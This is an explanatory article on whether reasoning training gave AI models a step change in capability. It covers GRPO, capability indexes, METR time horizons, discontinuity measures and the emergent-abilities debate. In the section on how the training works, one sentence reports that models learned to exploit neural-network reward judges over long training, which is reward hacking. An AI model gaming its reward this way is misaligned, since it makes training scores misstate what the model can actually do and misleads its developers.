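# Does training AI models to reason at length produce step changes in capability?

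## What is reasoning training, and what would count as a step change?

Reasoning training is a stage of language model training in which the developer gives the model problems with checkable answers, lets it write out long chains of steps, and rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way. DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed within six months, and the leading developers now all use the method. These models did far better than their predecessors at competition mathematics and programming, and many people called the improvement a step change. That can mean that the best models improved in a single jump, that they began to improve faster, or that a skill appeared suddenly partway through training.

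### How the training works

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, its developer feeds it an enormous body of writing and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A token is a word or a piece of one. R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a good running example because DeepSeek has been unusually open about its methods. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the underlying model was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, all from web pages and e-books, including a substantial amount of mathematics and code.

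The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given. That doesn't make it good at answering questions, so developers add post-training. Usually they first fine-tune the model on example answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model's outputs are scored and training shifts the model toward outputs that score well. Before developers introduced reasoning training, the scores mostly reflected which replies people found more helpful or better worded.

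A chain of thought is the working a model writes before its answer. By 2022 researchers had found that a prompt as simple as "Let's think step by step" gets a model to write this working, and that doing so improves its answers to complicated problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, noted in a primer on reasoning models that when the chains came from prompting alone, the original GPT-4 and similar models gained sharply less as the chains grew longer. Reinforcement learning on the chains themselves made longer ones worthwhile.

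DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, went straight from base model to reinforcement learning, so it shows the procedure in its simplest form. Each training step covers 32 questions, with 16 attempts, called rollouts, at each. The rollouts on a question differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. An automatic check marks all 512 rollouts. For mathematics, it compares the final answer, which the model must give in a set format, with the known one. For programming, it runs the code against prepared test cases. In the simplest scheme, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. DeepSeek also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between designated tags, but did not grade the intermediate steps. It did not use a second neural network as the judge because its researchers had seen models learn to exploit such judges over long training. Researchers call this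 general approach, in which an automatic check decides the reward, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The marks then have to become changes to the model. DeepSeek used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is now in wide use, and which in effect grades on a curve. Each rollout receives an advantage, the distance of its reward from the average of its own group, measured in the group's standard deviations:

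advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 rollouts for a question are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the correct rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. GRPO limits the update in two ways. It stops crediting a change once a rollout's probability has moved far enough from its old value, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. The process then repeats with the next 32 questions. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 of these steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

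PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, compares rewards with the expected reward, which it estimates using an additional network usually about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation the additional network would need.

When grading on a curve, though, the model learns nothing from a question if all 16 rollouts fail, because every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and so every advantage is 0. It also learns nothing if all 16 succeed. Strictly, the formula divides zero by zero in both cases, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantage zero. The model therefore learns only from questions it gets right some of the time, which is one reason performance on a skill might stay at zero for a long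 time and then rise quickly.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more (a lone correct rollout among 16 gets about +3.87), but it doesn't affect performance much. Khatri and colleagues trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems in three ways: dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all. Performance was similar each time. All three versions still compare each rollout with the group's mean.

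GRPO also assigns credit crudely. It gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so when an attempt goes wrong on the last line, the sound steps before it lose probability along with the mistake. Even so, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6 percent at the start of its training to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew steadily longer, without any reward for length. Khatri and colleagues report that this training took 3.75 percent as much computation as the pre-training.

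### What the scores measure

Those AIME percentages are pass@1 figures, meaning the chance that a single attempt solves a problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If a model solves a given problem a quarter of the time, its pass@1 on that problem is 25 percent, and its pass@k approaches 100 percent as k grows. Researchers use the gap between the two to study whether training gave a model a new ability or only made an existing one more reliable.

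Inference compute is the computation a finished model spends on answering. It grows with the length of the answers and the number of attempts. A model usually writes much more after reasoning training, which complicates any comparison with the same model before it, because extra inference compute can raise a score without further training. When DeepSeek let R1-Zero make several attempts at each AIME problem and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 77.9 to 86.7 percent.

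A single test is a poor instrument for following progress over years. Early models all score near zero on it, late ones all score near full marks, and it separates models only in between. Epoch AI's answer is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which places models on one scale by combining many tests. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. The fitting procedure, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, estimates a capability for each model, and for each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, so that these reproduce the observed scores as well as possible:

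expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have an estimated difficulty of about 145. But ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a model needs to gain only about 13 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on it, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

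The difficulties are estimated from overlaps in which models took which tests, rather than set by hand. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test, the middling model's results link the two tests, so the old and new models can be compared without having taken the same test. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the current coverage as 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, Epoch AI observed that a 5-point increase went with roughly a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR.

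The index's fit does not use release dates, so it does not smooth progress over time and could show a leap by the best models if one occurred. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting rapid accelerations as one of the index's uses. But such a leap would not necessarily come from training alone. When a model has several settings for how long it thinks, Epoch AI uses its best score on each benchmark, so a reasoning model's result also includes any gains from extra inference compute.

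Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an article that accompanies the paper, calls a single number for capability over-simplified. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the sharper objection that the distances on the scale come from modelling assumptions, much as the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This seems right, and it weakens claims of acceleration more than claims of a one-off leap. A scale that stretches gradually toward the top would make steady progress look like acceleration. It would create the appearance of a one-off leap only if it stretched sharply at exactly the scores where the new models arrived.

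### Three claims in one phrase

Suppose, using invented figures, that the best available model gains 10 points a year on some index and that developers adopt a new technique in time for year 3.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Level jump | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Change of slope | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |

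A level jump is a one-time rise of the best models above the earlier trend. Progress then continues at the old pace, so a 10-point lead over that trend, for example, stays at 10 points. To establish a level jump, you need earlier models whose scores are regular enough to predict the next one, and a new model that exceeds the prediction by more than the usual scatter. You also want results from some later models, in case the high score was a fluke of one developer's testing.

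A change of slope is a lasting change in how fast the best models improve. Here the lead grows to 30 points by year 5, which is three years of progress at the old rate. Identifying a change of slope takes a fair amount of evidence from after the event, because the bottom two rows of the table are identical in year 3. Someone who had only the first reasoning model's score and the earlier trend could not have known which of the two rows progress would follow.

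Sudden acquisition means that a skill goes from near-total failure to near-total success within a short stretch of a single training run. Suppose a developer tests one skill at five points in a run. Success rates of 2, 2, 3, 96 and 97 percent would show sudden acquisition, while rates of 2, 25, 50, 75 and 97 percent would show gradual improvement. Scores from only the base model and the finished one can't distinguish these cases, because both go from 2 to 97 percent. Distinguishing them requires testing individual skills at many points in the run and checking what else changed. R1-Zero's accuracy jumped at about step 8,200 of its training, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and the researchers attribute the jump to the new limit. The jump also doesn't fit the definition because the model was already solving a good share of the problems by then.

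Each of these claims can be true without the others. A model can improve smoothly over months of training and still look like a jump in level, because the public sees only the finished product. A model can also learn hundreds of small skills abruptly, at different times, while its average score follows a smooth curve. And a technique may improve the best models once without making the next improvement come any sooner.

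### Measuring a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) offers a way to judge whether a jump is big enough to count as a step change. It examined 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic, and measured each jump by how many years it ran ahead of the earlier trend. In its example, a technology is at 600 units and improving by 2 units a year when, five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but five years had passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

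AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is worth 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it is worth at least 100. It calls one robust if a researcher judges that the new point clearly breaks with a well-established trend and isn't just scatter around a noisy one. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* requires at least two earlier points, because otherwise there is no trend to compare the new one with. It also subtracts the elapsed time, so catching up after a long stall doesn't count as a discontinuity. The researchers usually wait for two surprising points in a row before they treat the faster rate as the new trend.

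On this measure, both altered rows in the table show a one-year discontinuity in year 3, because the best model gained two years' worth of progress in one. If the old rate of 10 points a year remains the standard in year 4, the level-jump row shows no discontinuity that year, while the change-of-slope row shows another one-year discontinuity.

History has examples of sudden jumps, of faster trends without a large jump, and of steady improvement that crosses a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the SS Great Eastern, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. On the most natural reading of the trend, that was a jump of around 400 years, and by many measures some forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. With jet-propelled cars, the rate of increase in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year,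 but the records came so close together that none stood far above the long-run average. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for sixteen years without any sudden change, but they could compete with liners only once their range reached the width of the ocean.

A jump and a change in the rate of progress are different things, but they tend to occur together. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and the group had picked its trends because they looked likely to contain jumps. Still, a jump is some reason to watch for faster progress afterwards.

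AI Impacts' unit, years of progress, suits AI better than its thresholds do. Ten years of progress at once is a very high threshold for a field in which two years is a long time, and some important developments have not met it. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest and turned much of the field toward deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the previous trend. That trend was very short, as Grace points out, so any conclusion drawn from it is shaky. Reasoning models present the same problem. The ECI leaves out models from before 2023, so the trend before o1 covers less than two years.

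## Did reasoning models rise above the earlier trend?

Reasoning models rose above the earlier trend on most of the measures that go back far enough to show it. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), o1 was more than a year ahead of the older models' trend, and the best models have since improved about twice as fast as that trend. It is less clear how much of this came from reasoning training, because models without it had started to improve faster several months before o1 came out.

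### Testing for an acceleration

The most careful test so far, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), looks for a speed-up on four measures. The first is the ECI, which Epoch's researchers extended back to March 2022 by adding a score for GPT-3.5. The second is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. The researchers built the other two indexes themselves, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML V2, the current version of the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. They took the logarithm of the time horizon so that doubling at regular intervals would plot as a straight line.

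They fitted eight curves to each measure. The table lists the curves from the slowest implied growth to the fastest. In the formulas, y is capability and t is time in years.

| Curve | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Progress at a constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models and the rest each get their own height and slope |
| Bent line | One line, or two that meet | A bend, if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters |
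| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Mild acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Acceleration at a constant rate |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Each year's gain is a fixed multiple of the last |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth that becomes infinite at date t₀ |

A flexible curve can usually fit past data more closely than a straight line can, so a good fit is weak evidence for it. The researchers therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted later models. For the ECI, they first fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions missed later scores. They then added the next model, refitted and measured again, repeating this through the data. They had decided in advance to rely mainly on the errors over the six months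 after each fit.

They also checked how robust each winning curve's lead was by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the versions with daily data. They treated any curve that beat the winner in at least 5 percent of these trials as a joint leader. More frequent model releases can also look like faster progress, so they assembled the data in four ways, one of which fills in the days between record-setting models with a straight line. The main conclusions held in all four.

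Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, fitting a separate line to reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. That line starts higher than the line for other models and climbs two to three times as steeply. But on any single measure, several accelerating curves predicted about as well, and some of those bend smoothly without a jump. The study is therefore strong evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it did so in a sudden step. The researchers also chose the separate line with some hindsight, because they already knew that reasoning models had done well.

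WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models taking this test get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at conditions like these. If that's right, the exception supports the idea that the training caused the speed-up, because scores accelerated where developers applied it. It also means that the speed-up is narrower than a general index makes it look. Another possible explanation is that WeirdML V2 has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect an acceleration.

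The three measures that did accelerate draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check automatically. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes that developers made within the same few months. They used more reinforcement learning, had models write out long chains of thought, and used more inference compute, and a trend line can't separate the effects of these changes.

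### The size of the jump

In September 2026 Epoch AI repeated the comparison with newer models, using only the ECI. It drew one line through the ten non-reasoning models that set a record for their kind, from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025), and another through thirteen record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The non-reasoning line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning line by 14.

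OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. On that date, the reasoning line is at 137.3 and the non-reasoning line is at about 132.6, a jump of 4.7 points. The non-reasoning line rises 6.4 points a year, so the jump equals about 0.73 years, or roughly nine months, of progress at the old rate.

Comparing individual models gives a somewhat larger figure. DeepSeek built R1 from the same pre-trained model as DeepSeek-V3, so comparing the two is close to a before-and-after test. For o1, the natural comparison is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model of December 2024. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one that reasons at length ("Thinking") and one that answers directly ("Instruct"). The ranges in brackets are 90 percent confidence intervals.

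| Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Gap in points | Years at 6.4 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: 133.12 (128.57–135.60) | R1: 139.72 (137.29–140.81) | 6.60 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: 135.16 (124.33–136.92) | o1: 142.67 (140.92–143.72) | 7.51 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 Instruct: 139.03 (135.44–141.00) | Qwen3 Thinking: 144.77 (142.65–147.60) | 5.74 | 0.9 |

The two intervals don't overlap in any of these pairs. Comparing opposite ends of the intervals puts R1's lead over V3 between 1.7 and 12.2 points, or three months to almost two years of progress at the old rate. For o1, the range is 4.0 to 19.4 points, or about seven and a half months to three years. These ranges overstate the uncertainty, because both scores would have to be badly wrong in opposite directions to reach either extreme.

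A level jump should also exceed the usual scatter around the old trend. Epoch AI's researchers calculated, in hindsight, what the next record-setting non-reasoning model would probably have scored on any given date. Their 90 percent range for the day of o1-mini's release runs from about 127.3 to 137.7, and o1-mini scored 136.6, near the top of that range. By mid-December the top of the range had risen to 139.2, and o1 scored well above it at 142.7. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored above the range, and R1 scored almost exactly at the top of it. So the first reasoning models didn't clearly break the trend, but the next few did, and they came from more than one developer.

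A jump equal to a year of progress is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but it is still large for this field. In an earlier version of the index, GPT-4 scored 7.2 points higher than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released a year before. R1's gain over V3 was almost as large, and DeepSeek released the two models 25 days apart.

### An acceleration that began too early

In another analysis, which uses ECI scores up to December 2025, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. If reasoning training caused the acceleration, it should have begun when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI fitted two lines that meet at a single break to the scores of the 17 models that set a record from December 2021 onward. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and kept the one with the smallest errors. The best fit rises by 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after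 it.

The bend seems fairly secure. When the researchers drew new samples from the 17 points and refitted, the bent line beat a straight one about 90 percent of the time on one standard test and about 80 percent on a stricter one. The date of the bend is much less certain, with a 90 percent interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024, but that whole interval falls before o1-preview came out.

Some of this mismatch comes from the method, which fits two lines that have to meet and so can't show a jump. If the data contain a jump, the best fit starts the steeper line early, so that it has already reached the higher level by the time the jump occurs. The two September lines, extended backwards, cross in early February 2024, seven months before anyone could use a reasoning model. A break in the spring of 2024 is therefore about what this method would find if the real change were a jump in September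 followed by faster progress.

That doesn't explain all of it, though, because non-reasoning models also began improving faster. In Epoch AI's September table, GPT-4 scores 126.2 in March 2023, and the next record-setter, Claude 3 Opus, scores only 126.5 almost a year later. Less than four months after that, and before o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0, a rate of 11 points a year. The pace then held up. A line fitted to the nine non-reasoning record-setters after GPT-4 also rises by about 11 points a year.

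The old rate of 6 points a year depends almost entirely on one model. GPT-4 is the first point on the trend line, nearly a year before the next, and its score is uncertain, with an interval from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were 122, the best models would have gained about 5 points over the following year instead of almost none. That would still be less than half the pace of 2024.

The jump in level still appears with this baseline. In December 2024, o1 was 7.5 points above the 11-point-a-year line, compared with 8.4 points above the 6.4-point-a-year line. In time, its lead falls from about sixteen months to about eight, because the steeper line gains each point faster. The evidence for a change in slope weakens more. By June 2026, the best reasoning model's lead grows to only 11.4 points over the steeper line, compared with 18.8 over the shallower one. Reasoning models still pull away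 from the steeper line, but slowly enough that it is debatable whether the slope changed much when they arrived.

The fairer baseline depends on whether 2023 was an ordinary year or an unusually slow one. The longer record, which includes models from 2021 and 2022, gives an earlier trend of 8.3 points a year, with a 90 percent interval of 6 to 11. That interval includes the slower baseline and barely reaches the faster one.

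### What METR's time horizon adds

METR's measure has a different basis, so it offers a partial check. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then runs AI models on the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls on tasks that take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on work that takes a person an hour, though the model itself may finish much sooner.

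METR originally combined three sets of tasks to cover a wide range of ability, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest includes research-engineering problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR also reads an 80 percent horizon off the same curve, which is always shorter than the 50 percent horizon. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, increased the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

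METR first estimated that the horizon doubles about every seven months. Its January 2026 update gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, compared with about 196 days for the full series since 2019. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes a fast trend followed by an even faster one that began sometime in 2024. The size and date of the change depend on how you fit the lines. Epoch AI, using an earlier version of METR's data, found a speed-up of only 40 percent and dated it to October 2024, a month after o1-preview was released.

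The individual models make a sudden jump look doubtful here. The horizons below come from that earlier version.

| Model | Release | Reasoning model | Horizon in minutes (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 5.4 (2.5–9.7) |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | No | 6.4 (2.9–12.9) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 18.7 (9.5–34.4) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Yes | 22.2 (11.6–40.8) |
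| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | No | 29.6 (14.0–59.1) |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 39.2 (17.6–84.4) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | No | 18.5 (9.0–33.8) |
| R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 26.9 (13.5–51.0) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 56.1 (29.3–93.4) |

The horizon nearly tripled between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model. o1-preview was only slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic's October update to Sonnet then passed it. o1 passed the updated Sonnet in December, but its horizon was about 1.3 times as long, an increase that would take less than three months at the old seven-month doubling time.

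The difference between the two measures is clearest for R1 and V3. R1's horizon is 1.46 times V3's, which is just under four months of progress at the old rate, but the two models are a year apart on the ECI. The confidence intervals on the horizons overlap so heavily that METR's data can't establish that R1 is better than V3. The gain in horizon is probably smaller partly because METR's tasks mostly involve completing a piece of software work, while R1's training rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems.

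Later reasoning models did much better, with OpenAI's o3 reaching 91 minutes in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 289 minutes that November. The April study's two-line fit to METR's data includes a jump as well as a steeper slope, but the early pairs suggest the jump was small. On this measure, reasoning models look less like a step change than a continuation of a faster trend that already included non-reasoning models.

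METR's *Featured Research* describes an analysis of nine benchmarks in fields including scientific reasoning, robotics, computer use and self-driving. It found rates of improvement broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling, which suggests the long-run trend isn't peculiar to programming. The analysis doesn't establish that the other fields sped up in 2024.

### Why progress may have quickened before o1

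Ordinary reinforcement learning from human ratings is unlikely to have caused the speedup, because OpenAI was already using it in InstructGPT, a model from January 2022. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a better candidate. Developers may have used it to improve models' programming before they trained any model to write long chains of thought, so models that answer directly could have benefited too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's strength at software tasks fits this idea. If it's right, the training method behind reasoning models did speed up progress, but it began to do so before any reasoning models existed. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the leading developers have published little about how they trained their models in early 2024.

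Developers could also have raised scores on both indexes by giving models more and cleaner training examples of mathematics and software engineering, without changing the kind of training.

It's also possible that the slow year before was the unusual one. GPT-4 came out well ahead of everything else, with an ECI score of 126.2. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 116.9 that December. No other developer's model passed GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. On this account, the best score stood still while rivals caught up, and gains were faster in 2024 partly because several companies were competing at the same level. A fair baseline would then average over the slow year and the fast one, much as the 6.4-point line does.

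These explanations are compatible, and the data are too sparse to show how much each contributed. They mostly address the change in slope. None of them explains why o1, R1 and Qwen3 Thinking scored between 5.7 and 7.5 points higher on the ECI than comparable models from around the same month. That jump is therefore better supported as an effect of reasoning models than the change in slope is.

### Has there been a second jump?

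For nearly two years after o1, the best publicly scored models stayed close to a single straight line on the index. GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the line in April 2026, and Claude Fable 5 half a point above it in June. Some people had expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much of the available computing power that developers could no longer expand that training quickly. By summer 2026, the index showed no clear sign of a slowdown.

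By November, a second jump looked possible. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a collection of charts on AI progress, puts the leading ECI score that month at 174, for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's September line projects 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90 percent range from 164.5 to 174.1. The new model is about 6 points above the reasoning trend, or five months ahead at the current rate, but still just inside that range. The comparison is also uncertain because Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds results, which changes older scores. GPT-4, for example, is at 126.2 in the September table and 122 in Globaia's chart. It would take one or two more models at this level to establish a second jump.

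Anthropic fits a version of the ECI, known as the AECI, to its models, including unreleased ones. Scores rose steadily until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which scored well above the trend line. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on that result, reports that the estimated speed-up depends on where the break in the trend is placed. The rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6, which came only two months before Mythos Preview. The 67.4 figure mostly measures the gap between two neighbouring models, so it is weak evidence of a lasting rate.

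METR then examined Anthropic for about 11 weeks from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff, and published its assessment on 5 November. Its central estimate was that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Globaia reports this as an increase from about 15 points a year to about 29. METR also found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before, according to *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* from Scripps News.

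Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, you could read Mythos as a single step, after which progress continued at its earlier pace. He argues that newer, unreleased models rule this out because they continue along the steeper trend. Other commentators cited by Globaia think a one-time jump from a single larger training run still fits the data equally well. With only about a year of data after October 2025, it's hard to be confident either way.

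METR's estimate calls for caution. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the speed-up fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. The lower figure may be an underestimate if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, but it may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and was partly catching up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also acknowledges that the index favours easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's rate of improvement has about doubled, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic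 Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would help others go faster.

METR's time horizon can't settle whether reasoning models rose above the earlier trend. It had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a further jump would be hard to detect.

Even if the second acceleration is real, METR doesn't attribute it to reasoning training. It guesses that about 80 percent of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. AI assistance could also affect the longer trend, because the reasoning line on the ECI includes models from 2026. If AI was already helping to build those models, part of the line's slope comes from that help rather than from the training method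 that o1 introduced.

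## Can steady improvement look like a sudden gain?

Yes. If a test gives credit only when every step of a long answer is right, a steady fall in models' error rates can raise scores from near zero to near full marks within a few model generations. A test of short questions can hide an improvement that matters a great deal on long tasks. A sudden rise on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the models changed suddenly.

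### How small errors multiply

Suppose a task takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. Suppose also that mistakes are independent, so that an error on one step doesn't make an error on the next more or less likely. The chance of getting two steps right is then p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is

P(success) = p^n

A model that gets 99 percent of steps right completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time. One that gets 99.9 percent right completes it 90 percent of the time. On a test of single steps, the two models would be less than one point apart.

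The same formula gives the length of task that a model completes half the time. Setting p^n to 0.5 and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

This is about 69 steps for the first model and 693 for the second. When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.693 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes can handle tasks ten times as long.

The table below follows an invented series of models, each of which makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before.

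| Generation | Single steps right | 100-step tasks completed | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 2 | 96% | 1.7% | 17 steps |
| 3 | 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 4 | 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 5 | 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 6 | 99.75% | 78% | 277 steps |

Accuracy per step improves less with each generation, but success on 100-step tasks goes from rare in generation 2 to fairly dependable by generation 5. The task length in the last column doubles each time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to show that METR's time horizon could keep doubling even while gains in accuracy per step were shrinking. That doesn't establish that the horizon actually grew this way, since real software projects aren't strings of equally hard steps.

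### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were debating this effect before reasoning models existed. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which large language models have and small ones lack. On some tests, such as multi-digit arithmetic, models of increasing size all scored close to chance until one much larger model did far better. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted the rise.

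A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Under exact matching, a five-digit answer earns 1 if all five digits are right and 0 otherwise. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, its average score is roughly p^5, which stays low until p is high. The researchers tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on arithmetic problems. Exact matching produced the familiar jump, but when they rescored the same answers by the number of changes needed to correct each one, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, they also found that even the smaller models did better than chance, at rates too low for the original tests to detect.

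Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under just two of its 39 main scoring methods, exact matching and multiple-choice grading. The latter gives credit only if the model rates the correct option as the most likely. The researchers also created a jump themselves, using image models of increasing size. These models got steadily better at classifying single handwritten characters, but seemed to acquire the skill suddenly when the score required several correct classifications in a row.

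Some jumps remain when the measure changes, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that every jump is an artefact. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at many points in pre-training and scored multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gave to the right option. Performance still improved only after the pre-training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On an addition task, the models fell into distinct better and worse groups even under a continuous score.

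The statistical test that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps across BIG-Bench may also have been too strict. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent from four successively larger models would fall below the test's threshold for a jump.

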